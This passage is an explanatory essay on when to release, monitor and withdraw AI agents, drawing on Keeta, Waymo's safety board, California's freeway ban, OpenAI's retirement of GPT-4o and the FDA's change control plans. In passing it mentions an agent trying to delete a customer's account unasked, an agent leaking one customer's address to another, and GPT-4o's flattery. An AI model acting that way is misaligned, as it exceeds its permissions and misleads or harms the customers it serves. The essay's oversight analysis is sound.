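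The live step is less strict than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues give no threshold for it, and Keeta kept developing the round 1 version even though satisfaction with it was eight points lower than with GPT-5.4. The risk was limited because GPT-5.4 was still serving other customers. But the lack of a threshold leaves a lot to the person who gives the final approval, who would have to notice if forbidden refunds increased despite a good average.

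Waymo bases release decisions on 12 criteria, which it doesn't combine into a single score. According to Favarò and colleagues, several concern the driving itself, such as predicted collisions at each level of severity, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules, and stops that block other vehicles. One compares the car with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver, on how well it avoids collisions that other road users provoke. Others cover the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and resolved known problems on time.

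The company sets targets for each criterion before the evaluation. No criterion automatically outranks the others. One missed target rarely determines the decision, though single events have blocked releases.

Approval also covers how Waymo will use the new version. The company can exclude dense fog, limit total mileage, release the version gradually, or allow more driving in cities where it has better evidence. Like the shop's cap on refunds, a mileage limit reduces the total harm the system could do while its risk is uncertain.

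| | Keeta | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The version in use offline, GPT-5.4 live | Human-derived benchmarks and targets set in advance |
| How the results combine | An average of two scores | People's judgment of all 12 criteria |
| Outcome | Promote the candidate or keep the old version | Reject, or approve with limits on places, conditions and mileage |
| Final decision | A responsible person | A safety board |
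| Published threshold | Offline score only | None |

Outsiders can check whether Keeta followed its offline rule, but they can't do the same for Waymo because Favarò and colleagues don't publish any targets. Under Waymo's approach, fewer traffic jams don't automatically make up for more collisions, but a board that wants to release a version can more easily explain away a bad result. Waymo tries to limit this by having the board approve the targets early and a separate team test the reasoning. The shop could set firm limits on serious harms, as Keeta's definition of a successful replacement does, and use judgment for the rest.

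### Keeping an agent in use

The right release decision can change over time. Engineers who run large websites decide when to stop making changes by using an error budget, which is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. If the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and allows one wrong refund per 2,000 requests, its monthly budget is five. The team can keep releasing improvements until the number of wrong refunds exceeds the budget, after which it makes only repairs.

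An agent can go over budget without having got worse. If its error rate is exactly at the limit, it will send six or more wrong refunds in about 38% of months. The shop might therefore stop other changes and read the transcripts after the sixth wrong refund, but restore the previous version only after the tenth. An agent at the limit reaches ten in about 3% of months, while one with three times the permitted rate does so in 93%. The shop can check the count every day without adding false alarms because, unlike the measured gap in an A/B test, the count can only rise during the month.

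The shop also needs a reliable way to find the mistakes. If it relies on complaints, it will miss most overpayments, since few customers complain about receiving too much money. Staff should audit a random sample of payments and use the results to estimate the mistakes across all payments.

Some failures shouldn't be tolerated even once. If the agent shows one customer's address to another, the shop should pause it immediately. The team should write down all these triggers before release, because after an incident someone will usually argue that it doesn't count. The team should also rehearse switching back to the old agent, which may no longer work with the current payment software or policy. In that case, staff will have to take over.

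Changes to the agent or its surroundings can make earlier evidence out of date. A new model may follow the same instructions differently, and new users may ask for things that nobody tested. If the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the agent can make mistakes that weren't possible before. If the shop removes the approval step for refunds, its earlier records still show how often the agent proposed a wrong refund, but they no longer predict how many wrong refunds customers will receive.

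Waymo repeats its review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands to new areas or introduces new vehicles, according to *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Waymo made a similar commitment for new environments and operating conditions in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It still uses data from earlier versions where their behavior is relevant.

Keeta regenerates its simulated test when a written policy changes, and doesn't treat comparisons of scores across policy versions as controlled. But a policy can also change while an agent is serving customers, and Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how well their model follows a rule that changed after its training.

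### A good average and a dangerous setting

Waymo's published analyses of its own driving have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes the incidents that led to the order, which took effect on November 11. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Similar incidents on May 18 had already brought restrictions and corrective action, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of highway construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed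 the problem.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would have missed the danger. Even if people had been hurt, the overall injury rate might barely have changed. If 0.1% of all miles were near freeway construction and the cars were ten times as dangerous there as elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only 0.9%.

The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second freeway halt of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The wider pause makes sense if the cause is in the software, because a car in Phoenix could misread a closure as one in California did.

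One objection to the restriction is that passengers may now ride on freeways with human drivers, who could cause more injuries. Waymo's overall average includes other roads, so a comparison would need figures for freeways alone. It would also have to include the risk to construction workers, who don't benefit from the rides. The strongest argument for the restriction is the repeat of the May incidents, which showed that the earlier repairs hadn't worked.

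Favarò and colleagues list partial suspension as one of Waymo's options, and the safety integrity framework also suggests temporarily switching a system off on certain stretches of road. Similarly, if the shop's refund agent often misunderstands requests about damaged furniture, the shop can send those requests to staff and keep using the agent for shoes.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Since a rollback doesn't repair earlier mistakes, the shop should also estimate how much harm the agent could do before anyone notices a problem. If the agent handles 300 refunds a day, a fault affects 2% of them and the shop takes three days to notice, there will be 18 wrong refunds. The shop may be able to recover that money, but it can't undo the harm if the agent shows one customer's address to another.

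The shop should respond earlier to problems with actions it can't reverse. It can require approval for these actions and treat an attempt as seriously as a completed action. For example, if the agent tries to delete a customer's account without being asked and the software blocks it, the shop should investigate as though the deletion had succeeded, because the attempt is already a warning.

### Withdrawing a version that people like

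Withdrawing an agent can hurt people who rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after an outcry from paying customers. Sam Altman suggested that some of them were attached to the model for the "heartbreaking" reason that they had never had anyone support them before.

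In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, about two weeks later. It said some users had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and had preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI had since added ways to adjust the tone of newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model in their own software.

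But among hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. The low share also doesn't show how much GPT-4o mattered to them, since it was no longer the default and they had to select it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't prove that OpenAI should have kept it, because some of what they liked was the flattery that had made the model harmful. Their distress was still a harm caused by withdrawing it, and the company could reduce that harm by giving more notice and helping people move their work. A company may have to withdraw a dangerous version without notice, but if a version is only old, the company usually has time to find out who depends on it. It can also close the version to new users first, so that fewer people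 come to rely on it.

### When the numbers and the experts disagree

Experienced reviewers may distrust an agent even when its test results are good, as happened at OpenAI before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. It seems best to let reviewers delay a release but not approve one that has failed a safety limit. An unnecessary delay usually lasts a week or two, while a bad release can harm customers.

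An unconditional veto would also cause trouble, because reviewers could block any change that isn't to their taste. The shop can ask a reviewer who objects to point to transcripts or describe what they expect to go wrong. The team then has a fixed time to test that concern. For example, if a reviewer finds the agent evasive about failed payments, the team can run 200 failed-payment cases and have people read the replies. If they find no problem, the release can go ahead, with closer monitoring of those cases.

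Sometimes reviewers trust an agent even though its measured results are bad. The measure may be wrong, as when a faulty grader rejects correct answers. If so, the team should fix the measure and rerun both versions of the agent, because otherwise it could excuse any bad result by blaming the grader.

At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the safety board makes the final decision. Any senior leader can question the specialists directly, so a concern can reach the board even if the summaries leave it out. A small company doesn't need three levels, but it should name one person to decide, and that person's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date. Internal review also has limits. Waymo had all these arrangements in place, but its cars stayed on California's freeways until a state regulator ordered them off.

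### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this approach for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a device maker needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a maker can get a plan for future changes approved together with the device. The maker can then update the software without a new application for each change the plan covers, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

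A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which must be specific and testable. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Slides from the FDA give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the maker speed up the system as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20% faster and finds its accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's, so it can release this version without a new review. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't include that change.

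To keep small losses from adding up, the FDA also requires the maker to compare the device as modified by each change with the unmodified version, and to discuss the changes' cumulative effect. If another company seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to such a device, it has to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan. The FDA recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs, which many companies don't do when they edit an agent's prompt.

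This system works best for software with a narrow job and a stable measure of accuracy. An agent can do many more things, and a new language model could change nearly all of them, so few developers could describe such a change precisely enough for a plan. The shop could still write a similar plan of its own for smaller changes. The plan might let the team reword answers about delivery times after a regression test, but require a full review for anything that affects payments, identity checks or personal data.

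### A decision table for the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Before testing the candidate, it decides to allow at most one wrong refund in 2,000 and a success rate no more than two percentage points below that of January's agent. The table shows how the shop could respond to different results.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 varied simulated refunds, none wrong | Release to 5% of customers, with an employee approving every refund | The bound holds only for requests like the simulated ones |
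| 500 live requests, no wrong proposals | Let the agent pay up to $50 alone | The rate could still be 0.6%, but the cap limits the cost |
| 6,400 live requests per version, none wrong; success 0.3 points below January's agent (−1.7 to +1.1) | Release to everyone and raise the cap in steps | The candidate meets both limits |
| The same, but success 1.0 point lower (−2.4 to +0.4) | Don't release further; revise the agent or collect more data | The loss could exceed two points |
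| Four wrong refunds in a month, all among 400 requests in Spanish | Send refund requests in Spanish to staff | The average hides a serious fault |
| Sixth wrong refund in a month | Stop other changes and read the transcripts | The month is over budget, possibly by chance |
| Tenth wrong refund in a month | Restore the previous version | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
| One customer's address shown to another | Pause the agent immediately | Nobody can undo the harm |
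| New model, or a new tool for changing addresses | Start again from the first row | The old evidence covers a different agent |
| All limits met, but two experienced reviewers object | Wait up to a week and test their concern | A short delay costs less than a bad release |

The third row takes about five and a half weeks if the shop splits its customers equally between the two versions. If two rows apply, the shop should make the more cautious decision.

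The four wrong refunds in Spanish are within the monthly budget of five, so a team that looked only at the total would do nothing. But at the permitted rate, 400 requests would produce four or more wrong refunds in only about one month in 17,000. Even a shop that checked 20 groups of customers every month would very rarely see such a result by chance.
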